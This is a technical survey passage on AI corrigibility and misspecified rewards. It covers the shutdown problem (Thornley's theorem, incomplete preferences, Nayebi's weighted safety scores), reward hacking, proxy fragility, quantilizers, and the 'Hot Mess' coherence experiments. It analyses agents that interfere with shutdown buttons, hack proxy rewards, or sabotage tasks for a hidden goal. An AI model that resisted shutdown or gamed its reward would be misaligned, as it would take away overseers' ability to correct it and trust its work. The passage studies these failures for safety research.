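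The pair can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The human then decides only about modern code, so she allows it on version 2.0 and blocks it on version 1.0. The average payoff is $(3 - 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 7/4$. Garber and colleagues report that this is the only optimal pair of policies. It beats always waiting by a clear margin, so small changes to the payoffs will not make full deference optimal.

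If the assistant knows nothing relevant beyond what the human knows, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant always defers. If the human knows nothing relevant beyond what the assistant knows, there is an optimal pair in which it never defers. Between these cases, giving the human more information or the assistant less can make the assistant defer less.

The robot in this game shares the human's payoff and bypasses the human for the human's benefit, but it still fails a definition of corrigibility that requires it to leave the decision to people. A developer who wants a guarantee that the robot will defer even when deferring lowers the payoff has to get it from something other than the robot's goal of helping.

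### Thornley's theorem and incomplete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley examines what such a guarantee requires in *The shutdown problem* (2024). He asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In Thorstad's restatement, the agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make it more likely.

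Thornley's theorem implies that if the agent prefers what it expects with the button unpressed to what it expects after a press, it will reliably try to prevent the press. If it prefers the reverse, it will reliably try to cause one. Several of his assumptions are standard in decision theory, including transitive preferences and a preference for higher chances of better outcomes. He also assumes that the agent doesn't care about manipulating the button itself, only about what follows.

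The proof from these assumptions is short. Suppose carrying on has a utility of 10 and shutting down 9.9, and the agent can reduce the chance of a press from 50 to 10 per cent. Leaving the button alone then has an expected utility of 9.95, and interfering has 9.99. Since interfering doesn't itself reduce utility, even a slight preference is enough to make the agent interfere. It leaves the button alone only if it has no preference between carrying on and shutting down, which under a single utility function requires an exact tie.

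Thornley therefore proposes giving the agent *incomplete preferences*. An agent can lack a preference between two options because it is indifferent or because it has a *preferential gap*, and a small improvement to one option, called a *sweetening*, distinguishes the two cases. A person who is indifferent between two envelopes containing ten dollars each will prefer either one if someone adds a dollar to it. A person with a preferential gap between a jewelled egg and a lost wedding album may still have no preference if the egg comes with a dollar.

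One way to represent gaps is to give the agent two utility functions and let it prefer an option only when both rank it higher. Suppose staying on has the values 3 and 0 under the two functions, and shutting down has the values 0 and 2. Staying on is better by 3 under the first function and worse by 2 under the second, so the agent has a gap. The gap remains if we add 1 to both values of staying on, which changes the differences to $+4$ and $-1$, or to both values of shutting down, which changes them to $+2$ and $-3$.

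If we plot the two differences as a point in the plane, gaps fill the two open quadrants where the differences have opposite signs, which is half the plane. Indifference occurs only at the origin. To leave the button alone, an agent with one utility function needs an exact equality, while an agent with two needs only a pair of strict inequalities.

The margin is finite in this representation, however. If staying on improves by more than 2, both functions favour it and the agent has a reason to resist shutdown. Under Thornley's proposal, the agent should therefore have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, so that no prize, however large, makes it prefer a longer run to a shorter one.

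Thorstad describes an attempt by Carissa Cullen and colleagues to train such agents in gridworlds, simple games in which an agent moves between squares and collects coins. The reward encourages the agent to vary the length of its runs and to collect as many coins as possible at each length. A *neutrality* score measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the available lengths. With two lengths, an even split scores 1 and a split of 45 to 55 scores 0.993, so an agent can score very close to the maximum without splitting its choices exactly evenly. The trained agents scored nearly the maximum both for neutrality and for coins collected at each length.

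### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues that the theorem leaves out the most important part of the situation, the request to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. The dog's unconditional preference is to eat, but it prefers to obey when given the command.

A request can change an agent's preference by changing its beliefs. Suppose carrying on is worth 10 if all goes well and $-500$ if it leads to a catastrophe, and shutting down is worth 0. If the agent puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent, carrying on has an expected value of 4.9, so the agent prefers it. An urgent request from its overseers might raise that estimate to 10 per cent. The expected value then falls to $-41$, so the agent strictly prefers to shut down. This preference is as robust as the one in the off-switch game, and it relies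 on the same belief, that the overseers know something the agent doesn't.

An agent may also care about the request for its own sake. If it wants to respect people's wishes, it prefers a history in which it complies with a request to one in which it ignores the request, even if everything afterwards is the same. That contradicts Thornley's assumption that the agent doesn't care about manipulating the button. Thornley argues that developers would find it hard to train an aversion to manipulating it. Thorstad answers that they need to train this aversion only if the agent would otherwise be willing to ignore a warning of catastrophe, and that Thornley has not shown that it would be.

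Thorstad's objection is strongest for agents that care about people's wishes and trust their warnings. An agent that has other goals, or is confident its overseers are mistaken, has little reason to act on a request, and Thornley's theorem applies fully to it.

Thorstad's second objection is that neutral agents can perform poorly. In one gridworld, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. A conventional agent presses the button whenever the extra time lets it collect more coins. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, no matter how many coins it loses by not pressing it. Thorstad compares this to a taxpayer who reasons that he will be richer if he hasn't paid his taxes, whether or not he goes to jail. The taxpayer ignores his influence on whether he goes to jail, just as the neutral agent ignores its influence on how long it runs.

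If a short run is worth 1 coin and a long one 100, the neutral agent averages 50.5 coins, 49.5 fewer than the conventional agent. The loss can be arbitrarily large in coins, but with two lengths it can't exceed half of what the conventional agent earns. With more lengths, the agent can lose a larger share. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues are aware of this loss. Whether it is acceptable depends on how likely the agent is to resist shutdown without the training.

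### The money pump

Critics also dispute whether capable agents could keep incomplete preferences, because a gap seems to expose an agent to a *money pump*, a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own preferences. For example, the agent with two utility functions might start with the option of staying on, with values 3 and 0. It has no preference against swapping this for shutting down, with values 0 and 2. Someone then offers a worse version of staying on, with values 2 and $-1$. The agent has no preference against that swap either. If it makes both swaps, it loses one unit of value on each function.

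Defenders reply that the agent need not make both swaps. It can follow a rule never to choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. The agent will then refuse the worse version of staying on if it has already given up the better one. If the agent can foresee the trades on offer and its strict preferences are transitive, following the rule prevents this kind of loss and never requires the agent to act against a preference.

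Critics reply that an agent with this rule may gradually come to behave just like one that has complete preferences and maximises a single utility function, because its earlier choices restrict its later ones. Thornley's side answers that almost any behaviour maximises some utility function if the outcomes include enough detail about what happened before. Describing the agent this way doesn't show that it will resist shutdown. The rule makes the agent's choices depend on its memory, so a developer would have to check that training preserves the rule as well as the gaps in the agent's preferences.

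### Ranked values

A developer can make obedience outrank everything else, rather than remove the agent's preference about shutdown. Benavoli and colleagues trace Thornley's result to the assumption that a person's preference about shutdown is independent of the rest of the task. In their model, her preference depends on what she says, so if she asks for shutdown, she prefers shutdown. They then give the shutdown instruction *lexical priority*, meaning that no amount of success at the task can compensate for disobeying it.

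Lexical priority gives obedience an unlimited margin over the task, but it can bring back the need for ties, because the agent considers the task only when its options score equally on obedience. If the score is a simple yes or no, many options will tie. If it is a number estimated by a neural network, one option may score 0.9999 and another 1, and the agent will choose the second even if that option is far worse for the task.

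Nayebi uses large but finite weights instead. His agent adds up five scores, in order of decreasing weight:

1. Deference is $+1$ for waiting for human approval and $-1$ for acting alone or switching itself off.
2. Switch access is a penalty for changing the probability that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness is $+1$ if everything the agent says is true and $-1$ otherwise.
4. Caution is a penalty for changing how well the agent could achieve a range of other goals.
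5. Task performance lies between $-B$ and $B$.

The total is a single number, as in ordinary reward maximisation. The design avoids Turner's impossibility result because it rewards waiting as well as the final state.

Nayebi requires each safety score to carry enough weight that a violation always loses more than it gains. Suppose the weights are 100, 60, 40, 20 and 1, $B=1$, and any irreversible action lowers the caution score by at least 0.5. Acting without approval loses 200 points, and the agent could gain at most 80 from lying, 20 from incautious actions and 2 from the task, so waiting scores at least 98 points higher. The corresponding margins are 58 for truthfulness and 8 for caution. Nayebi proves that, under these conditions, every optimal policy in a one-step game waits for approval, tells the truth and takes no irreversible step.

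These inequalities are strict, so they still hold under small learning errors. If the agent exactly maximises a learned total that is off by less than 4 at every possible history, the errors can't reverse even the smallest lead. Nayebi's own theorem, which also covers imperfect planning, bounds the probability of a violation by a constant times the sum of the planning error and four times the learning error. For these weights the constant is about 0.15, so with no planning error, the learning error must stay below 0.016 to guarantee a failure rate under 1 per cent.

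The paper's abstract refers to mean-squared error, an average that training can reduce directly, but the theorem's proof uses a stricter condition, a bound on the largest error over all histories. Suppose the learned total is exact on 9,999 of 10,000 histories and too high by 20 on the other. The mean-squared error is only 0.04, but an error of 20 is more than enough to make an incautious action look best, and an agent that searches for the highest total is likely to find that history.

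Nayebi extends the result to many steps and to copies that the agent creates, which inherit the same scores. This version requires each lead to exceed $2M\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount rate and $M$ is the sum of the first four weights and $B$ times the fifth. The lead for caution is always smaller than the fourth weight, and $M$ is more than four times that weight, so the condition can hold only if $\gamma$ is below one ninth. The guarantee therefore covers only agents that value a reward one step away at less than a ninth of an immediate one. The error bound also grows rapidly with the number of steps. When $\gamma$ is 0.05, ten steps multiply it by more than 500 billion.

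## Whether an almost correct reward function is safe to optimise

Nayebi's guarantee requires a learned total with no large errors. Any reward function that developers write by hand or learn from data is only a proxy for what they want, so it may contain such errors. Almost no proxy is safe in the strict sense that improving it can never make things worse, but many are safe if developers can accept a small loss. How they measure a proxy's error then matters a great deal.

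### Hackable rewards

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in strictly opposite orders, and *unhackable* otherwise. A tie under either function doesn't count as a disagreement. If the proxy and the true reward are unhackable, a policy change that raises the proxy return cannot lower the true return.

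Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and whose return is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans. Suppose the true reward for each room is 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that ignores small differences between rooms can also be either hackable or unhackable. If the true rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives each room 1 is unhackable. If the kitchen's true reward is 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5, above cleaning the kitchen.

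These verdicts assume that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can instead clean each room with any probability, and every room is again worth 1, the proxy that omits the kitchen becomes hackable. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 under both rewards. Cleaning the kitchen for certain and the attic with probability 0.9 earns 0.9 under the proxy but 1.9 under the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues' first theorem generalises this. On any set of policies that contains an open set, two unhackable reward functions must rank all the policies identically, unless one of them is *trivial*, meaning it gives every policy the same return.

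The proof uses the fact that expected return is linear in a policy's discounted visit counts for each state-action pair. Policies with equal returns therefore lie on a flat surface in the space of these counts, and the return rises fastest at right angles to that surface. Small changes to a policy inside an open set can move its visit counts in every direction the environment allows. If the returns from two reward functions rise fastest in different directions, some small change raises one return and lowers the other, so the pair is hackable. If they rise fastest in the same direction, linearity means that both reward functions rank all policies the same way.

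Considering only policies whose proxy return is within some fixed distance of the best doesn't help, because these policies still contain an open set, however small the distance. The same is true of nearly deterministic policies.

### The size of the unhackable set

The theorem makes it possible to calculate how thin the set of unhackable proxies is. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, a reward function consists of $SA$ numbers. The visit counts vary in only $S(A-1)$ independent directions, because the action probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves

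$$SA - S(A-1) = S$$

dimensions of changes to the reward that do not affect the ranking. They are the changes made by potential shaping, which has one potential per state. Multiplying the reward by a positive number also preserves the ranking and adds one more dimension. The reward functions equivalent to a given non-trivial one therefore form a set of dimension $S+1$, which has codimension $S(A-1)-1$.

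This set has measure zero whenever $S(A-1)$ is at least 2. With ten states and four actions, for example, a reward function has 40 numbers and the set has 11 dimensions, so a proxy must satisfy 29 independent equations to belong to it. The trivial reward functions have only $S$ dimensions, so including them still leaves a set of measure zero. If a developer's errors come from any distribution with a density, the proxy is hackable with probability one. The exception is an environment with a single binary choice, such as the two-state shutdown example, where the equivalent reward functions fill half the plane.

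The opposite holds if only finitely many policies are available. Suppose a reward function ranks them strictly, and the smallest difference between their returns is $m$. A proxy that changes every return by less than $m/2$ preserves this ranking. Each strict ranking therefore corresponds to an open set of reward functions. Reward functions that produce ties between policies with different visit counts lie on finitely many hyperplanes, which have measure zero.

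A robot that either always or never cleans each of three rooms has eight possible policies. If cleaning the rooms is worth 1, 1.5 and 2, the returns are 0, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4.5, and the smallest difference is 0.5. Changing each room's reward by less than one sixth changes any difference by less than 0.5, so the policies keep the same ranking. Skalse and colleagues also prove that for any finite set containing policies with different visit counts, some non-trivial proxy is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward. To construct this proxy, they gradually turn the true reward towards its negative and stop as soon as some strict preference between policies becomes a tie.

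The safe margin can be tiny, though. An environment with ten states and four actions has 1,048,576 deterministic policies. If their returns all differ and lie between 0 and 1, two of the returns are within about a millionth of each other, so an error of half a millionth could reverse their order.

Neither result clearly covers a language model. The model can represent infinitely many policies because it samples its answers, but these policies contain no open set because it has far more possible prompts than weights. Skalse and colleagues leave such cases partly unresolved, giving one infinite set of policies that allows a non-trivial unhackable pair and another that does not.

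They also concede that their definition may be too strict. It counts a policy with a low proxy return and a high true return as evidence of hackability, even if training is unlikely to find that policy. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to discover a way to solve climate change. They suggest counting a reversed ranking only if the loss of true return exceeds some threshold.

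### The loss from a small error everywhere

With such a tolerance, the safe set becomes thick. Let $f$ be the true value of each outcome and $g$ the proxy, and suppose that they differ by at most $e$ everywhere. If $x$ is the best outcome under $f$ and $y$ is the best under $g$, then

$$f(y) \;\ge\; g(y) - e \;\ge\; g(x) - e \;\ge\; f(x) - 2e.$$

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because $y$ maximises $g$. Optimising the proxy therefore loses at most $2e$ of true value. The bound can't be improved, because a proxy can assign $1-e$ to two outcomes whose true values are 1 and $1-2e$, and the agent may then choose the worse one.

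The same reasoning applies to policies and their returns. If every policy's proxy return is within $e$ of its true return, switching to a policy with a higher proxy return lowers the true return by at most $2e$. With a discount rate of 0.9, an error of at most 0.01 in the reward at each step adds up to an error of at most 0.1 in the return. Such a switch then lowers the true return by at most 0.2, even though the pair of reward functions is almost certainly hackable in the strict sense.

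*On the fragility of values* makes a similar argument about an agent that maximises the correct utility function $U$ plus some other function $W$. If one unit of utility is a small amount on $U$'s scale, the resulting world will still be good. The bound implies the same when $W$ lies between 0 and 1, because the agent then loses at most one unit of $U$. The post concludes that values are fairly robust once fully specified, and that the initial specification is the fragile part.

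### Leaving out something people value

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, the desire not to repeat the same thing endlessly. Such a mind might spend the rest of time replaying one highly optimised experience. Yudkowsky thinks that leaving out some other values would be as bad, but not that every omission would be. This is compatible with the $2e$ bound because $e$ is enormous here. Deleting boredom changes only one item in a long list of values, but it raises the rating of an endlessly repetitive future from almost worthless to excellent.

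Most of the essay's supporting argument is in Yudkowsky's earlier posts. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a mathematical version. In its model, the state of the world has several attributes that people value, each attribute has a minimum, and increasing any of them uses up a limited resource. The proxy covers only some of the attributes. If optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum, because otherwise the agent could reduce that attribute further and use the freed resources to increase one that the proxy rewards.

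The paper's example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four. No attribute can fall below zero, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best allocation is 5 each, for a true value of 20. Optimising a proxy that adds only revenue and engagement raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces the other two to zero, for a true value of 14.1.

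Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. First, for every level of true value, the feasible states with at least that value must form a closed and bounded set. Second, some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough.

Neth (2026) argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that these conditions are both too weak and too strong. They are too weak because the closed-and-bounded condition alone does not show that people end up worse off than they started. For example, if the four attributes of the recommendation system all start at 3, optimising the proxy raises the total from 12 to 14.1. The conditions are also too strong, since they exclude any value function with a limit to how bad things can get, and a proxy can clearly do harm even when such a limit exists.

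Neth's preferred condition, *Actual Balance*, holds when some omitted attribute is now above its minimum and every feasible state that puts that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present state. In the example, the highest possible total with one attribute at zero is 17.3, so the condition holds if all four attributes start at 4.5, for a total of 18, but not if they all start at 3. Like the original result, Neth's concerns the long-run effect of optimisation, not how soon the harm begins.

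Giving an attribute too little weight is much less harmful here than omitting it. The optimum has a true total of 19.97 if the proxy gives diversity and well-being a weight of 0.9 instead of 1, and 15.5 if the weight is 0.1. In the model, every attribute also competes for the same resources. *On the fragility of values* includes the objection that an economy can produce a great deal of something without anyone maximising it, as the modern world does with carbon dioxide. An omitted attribute could therefore survive if it is a by-product of a rewarded one.

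### Proxies that are wrong in few places

A proxy can include everything people value and still lead to disaster. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask which tests of similarity between an agent's value function $g$ and the human value function $f$ exclude every dangerous $g$. In their setup, researchers train the agent until $g$ passes the test, and then let it optimise the world.

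They model an optimiser as a rule that takes an initial probability distribution over world states, a target $g$ and a number $k$ that measures optimising power, and returns a new distribution. At $k=0$ the distribution stays the same. As $k$ grows, the expected value of $g$ never falls, and in the limit all the probability is concentrated on states where $g$ is close to its maximum. One example, the Boltzmann optimiser, multiplies each state's initial probability by $e^{kg}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1.

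A proxy is *catastrophic* if the expected value of $f$ tends to its lowest possible level as $k$ grows, whatever the starting distribution and the optimiser. It is *$\eta$-catastrophic* if the expected value ends up at or below $\eta$. Cross and colleagues study these proxies in three frameworks.

**Attributes.** Here the agent values every attribute that people value, and more of each is always better, but the agent may trade them off differently than people do. If the possible combinations of attributes are bounded, an $\eta$-catastrophic proxy exists exactly when some *Pareto-optimal* state (one where no attribute can increase unless another decreases) is worth $\eta$ or less to people. In the recommendation example, one such state has 10 units of revenue and nothing else, so a proxy that values all four attributes can still halve the achievable total of 20, but it can't reduce the total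 to zero. A fully catastrophic proxy requires an unusual set of possible states, in which some state is neither better nor worse than any other on all attributes.

When there are finitely many states and values lie between 0 and 1, a proxy $g$ passes the test if it differs from people's values $f$ on at most a share $\beta$ of the states. If people consider no state perfect and don't value all states equally, a catastrophic proxy passes exactly when $\beta$ is at least one divided by the number of states. Raising the worst state's value to 1 and leaving the others unchanged produces such a proxy. If $\beta$ is smaller, only $f$ passes.

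When people consider some states perfect and $f$ takes at least three values, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about every perfect state and at least one other state. With 100 perfect states, that means at least 101 errors.

The paper illustrates this with an agent that controls two railway switches. Two trains are approaching a junction, and they will crash if both turn. The last column of the table adds a proxy with a small error in every state, for comparison.

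| Switch setting | Human value | Catastrophic proxy | Proxy with small errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.05 |

The catastrophic proxy is wrong in one state out of four. If all four states start out equally likely, a Boltzmann optimiser with $k=10$ that optimises this proxy causes a crash 70 per cent of the time and achieves an expected human value of 0.26. The same optimiser achieves 0.87 when it optimises the human values instead.

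Twenty two-way switches have $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ settings. If none of them is perfect, excluding every catastrophic proxy requires a disagreement rate below about one in a million.

In the continuous case, a state is a list of $n$ numbers between 0 and 1, and value functions are continuous and take both the values 0 and 1. A proxy $g$ passes the test if, for a state drawn from a distribution with a density, the probability that $g$ differs from $f$ by more than $\alpha$ is less than $\beta$. Cross and colleagues prove that for every $f$ and every positive $\alpha$ and $\beta$, some catastrophic proxy passes. Their proxy stays close to $f$ except around a narrow spike, which rises to 1 at one of the worst states, and a narrow dip, which falls to 0 elsewhere. It also needs small adjustments to the most extreme values. However strict the test is, the spike and the dip can be made narrow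 enough for the proxy to pass.

This proof allows spikes of any steepness. If instead neither function can change by more than 10 per unit of distance, measured as the largest change in any coordinate, then with $\alpha=0.1$ a catastrophic proxy must fail the comparison at every state within 0.045 of the worst one. In one dimension this region covers at least 4.5 per cent of the states, so a test with uniform sampling and $\beta$ below 4.5 per cent excludes every catastrophic proxy. In ten dimensions the region may cover only about three parts in $10^{14}$. Smoothness still makes the exclusion possible in principle, but $\beta$ would have to be below that fraction, which is far too small to check by random sampling.

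### What training controls

The two proxies in the railway table show how much the choice of distance matters. The catastrophic proxy differs from people's judgments in a quarter of the states, and its largest error is 1. The other differs in every state, but its largest error is 0.05. By the $2e$ bound, optimising the second proxy can lose at most 0.1, and it actually loses nothing because that proxy still ranks the safest setting first.

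Training usually controls something closer to a disagreement rate. A developer who learns a reward function from human judgements minimises the average loss on a sample of cases. A small average error limits how often large errors occur. If the average error is 0.001, at most 1 per cent of cases drawn from the same distribution can have errors above 0.1. But, as with Nayebi's learned total, the average puts almost no limit on the error in a single rare case. Optimisation also moves the agent away from the sampled distribution towards cases that the proxy overrates.

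Random testing has the same weakness. To be 95 per cent confident that a proxy for the 20-switch railway agrees with people in all 1,048,576 settings, a developer would need about 3.1 million random tests without a single disagreement. Checking every setting once would take about a third as many tests.

Developers can also collect feedback on the states that an optimised policy visits, which is more likely than random sampling to find the reward errors that matter. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) first trains a policy on the proxy and then asks people to compare its behaviour with that of a safe reference policy. Where people disagree with the proxy, the method mainly lowers the reward for the behaviour it overrated, and then retrains the policy. According to the paper, a proxy can produce a very poor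 policy even when correcting a few transitions would be enough to fix it. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, the method matched or beat all the alternatives tested.

### How common harmful proxies are

Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but acknowledge that they haven't shown that training is likely to produce one. They call the spiked proxy in their proof "not particularly natural". To estimate the likelihood, they would need a probability distribution over the proxies that training can produce. They suggest one that favours simple functions, but point out that the estimate would depend on the programming language used to measure simplicity.

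An almost correct reward function can be very unlikely to cause a catastrophe in the strict sense and still be almost certain to make optimisation useless. Suppose the best setting of the 20-switch railway is worth 0.9, and training assigns the wrong value to one setting in 10,000. As a crude distribution, let these 105 settings be chosen at random and each given a random value between 0 and 1. The chance that the single worst setting is among them is only one in 10,000, but the chance that at least one of them gets a value above 0.9 is more than 99.99 per cent. An agent that maximises this proxy therefore almost always picks a random setting, which is on average no better than leaving the switches to chance.

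The assumption that errors are independent and unrelated to the true values matters a great deal. If errors are small everywhere, the $2e$ bound applies and the loss is small. Real errors probably fall between these cases. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. This result shows that the problem isn't confined to contrived spikes, but it is a poor estimate of how often ordinary training goes wrong, because Pan and colleagues designed the proxies to study misspecification.

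### Optimising less

Developers can also reduce the harm from rare errors by limiting how hard the agent optimises. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. It presents Jessica Taylor's design for a more limited agent, the *quantilizer*, which picks at random from the top-scoring share $q$ of actions instead of taking the one with the highest score.

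A quantilizer picks at random from the top share $q$ of actions, as ranked by the proxy, so a low disagreement rate limits how often it picks a misrated one. If the proxy misrates a share $\beta$ of all actions, these make up at most $\beta/q$ of the top group, even if all of them are in it. In the 20-switch railway with one error in 10,000, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1 per cent of settings chooses a misrated one at most 1 per cent of the time, while a maximiser almost always chooses one. Most of the other settings in the top group are good, because the proxy rates them correctly.

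The protection weakens as $q$ shrinks, and it disappears when $q$ is no larger than $\beta$. The developer has to measure the error rate on the same distribution of actions that the quantilizer draws from. The risk also adds up over repeated choices. If good actions are rarer than $q$, the quantilizer will usually miss them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two other remedies. In the first, the agent must hold the omitted attributes constant, so any gain under a suitable proxy is also a real gain. In the second, people replace the proxy at regular intervals with one that covers the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require. This improves the true value as long as the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up. Under further assumptions about the shape of the value function and the constraint, combining the two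 remedies reaches the best possible state.

Neth objects that both remedies may require developers to measure attributes they left out because they were too hard to measure. He finds it more realistic to optimise the best available proxy and stop when things start getting worse. People would still have to notice the decline, which may be delayed or have other causes. The agent would also have to accept being switched off, although Neth thinks this is probably easier to achieve than finding an optimal proxy for every state.

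## Stable goals: coherent optimisers and basins of attraction

The theorems on flawed proxies assume an agent that keeps working towards one fixed target. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) doubt that such agents are easy to produce. They argue that systems optimising a fixed loss have measure zero among all dynamical systems. A *dynamical system* is a rule for how a state changes over time. A language model counts as one because each word it writes changes the text from which it chooses the next. They specify neither the space of systems nor the measure, and the claim also depends on how strictly one defines an optimiser.

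### Exact and approximate optimisers

A family of linear systems makes the claim precise. Let the state $x$ be a list of $d$ numbers that changes at the rate $Mx$, where $M$ is a fixed $d \times d$ matrix, and let the loss be half the squared distance from the origin. Exact gradient descent on this loss heads straight for the origin from every starting point. With two coordinates, this requires both off-diagonal entries of $M$ to be zero and the two diagonal entries to be equal. The systems that satisfy these three equations have measure zero under any distribution over the entries of $M$ that has a density.

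Even if any loss is allowed, the matrices $M$ that give gradient descent form a measure-zero set. The system performs gradient descent on some loss only if $M$ is symmetric, which requires $d(d-1)/2$ equations to hold. That is one equation for two coordinates and 4,950 for a hundred.

The space of all smooth dynamical systems has infinitely many dimensions and no usable notion of volume, but the systems that perform exact gradient descent form a shy set, the nearest equivalent of measure zero. If we add $\lambda$ times a fixed rotation to any system, at most one value of $\lambda$ can produce gradient descent. If two values did, the rotation itself would be gradient descent on some loss, which is impossible because a rotation returns to its starting point and gradient descent only goes downhill. However, a shy set can contain every function that a network of fixed size can compute, so this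 version of the claim implies nothing about trained networks.

In practice an optimiser only has to make progress. Suppose a system in the small family counts as an optimiser if its loss falls at every moment, from every starting state except the origin. The systems that meet this condition form an open set, so an optimiser that is altered slightly enough is still an optimiser. If $M$ is a two-by-two matrix with entries drawn independently from a bell curve centred on zero, about 15 per cent of systems meet the condition. About 25 per cent qualify if the state only has to approach the origin in the long run.

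The share that makes steady progress shrinks quickly with dimension because every diagonal entry of $M$ must be negative. The share is therefore at most $1/2^d$, which is less than one in $10^{30}$ for a hundred coordinates. In a blog post about their paper, Hägele and colleagues write that the number of constraints needed for steady progress often grows exponentially with dimension. Steady optimisers may thus be extremely rare among random systems without having measure zero.

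As with the count of safe functions, rarity among random systems is weak evidence of rarity among trained ones. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, quotes Claude Opus 4.5's reply that systems that write grammatical English also have measure zero among all dynamical systems, yet training produces them. RobertM accepts that coherent optimisers may take considerable effort to build, but notes that the leading AI companies are making that effort.

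The measure-zero argument also applies equally to good and bad goals, since none of the conditions on $M$ depends on whether people would endorse the loss. If the argument shows that a model is unlikely to pursue a harmful goal persistently, it shows the same for the intended goal.

### Are a model's errors consistent?

Hägele and colleagues' experiments address a different question, which is whether a model repeats the same mistake or makes different ones. They give a fixed model the same task many times and split its average error into two parts:

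$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the variance, summed over all questions, divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and close to 1 if nearly all the error comes from scatter.

The table shows the calculation for a four-option question whose correct answer is A. It uses the Brier score, one of the paper's error measures, which here gives a wrong answer an error of 2.

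| How the model answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A half the time, B half the time | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A 90% of the time, B 10% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| A 90% of the time, otherwise B, C or D equally | 0.2 | 0.013 | 0.187 | 0.93 |

The last two rows have almost equal scores, although the mistakes are all the same in the third row and scattered in the fourth. This is a weakness in the measure, because a model that sabotaged one task in ten, always in pursuit of the same hidden goal, could score as highly incoherent. RobertM similarly objects that a model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias counts as very incoherent although it almost never fails, while a rock counts as perfectly coherent.

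The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all current in the summer of 2025. The tasks were science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), 500 software repairs graded by unit tests (SWE-bench Verified), and questions about safety-related attitudes, such as willingness to accept shutdown. Each model attempted each item at least 30 times. For the science and general-knowledge questions, the 30 attempts were three samples for each of ten sets of worked examples.

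Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning, or with the number of actions in the coding tasks, for every model and every kind of task. Harder questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer half had markedly higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy. Raising the reasoning budget through the models' settings had a much smaller effect, slightly lowering error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

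*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) offers a different explanation for the comparison within questions. Any model can make a plausible case for more of the options in a long chain of reasoning than in a short one. The effect would then come from the questions rather than the models. The correlation still holds, so anyone who relies on a model for long tasks should still expect its failures to vary. But this explanation weakens the inference that long reasoning makes a model lose track of its goal.

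The results for model size are mixed. As Qwen3 models grew, their error-incoherence fell on easy questions and stayed level or rose noisily on the hardest ones. RobertM points out that in the Gemma 3 family, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the fifth. Hägele and colleagues' blog post now calls the relationship inconsistent. The paper also includes an older survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. But people also rank companies as less coherent than worms without concluding that companies have less power, so the survey has little bearing on how dangerous an entity is.

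### Training a network to be an optimiser

An experiment by Hägele and colleagues comes closer to the measure-zero claim. They trained small transformers, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser descending a bowl-shaped loss in four dimensions. The training data came from 20,000 paths of 4,096 steps each. They then had each network generate 2,048 steps from 4,096 starting points and measured how far it ended from the minimum.

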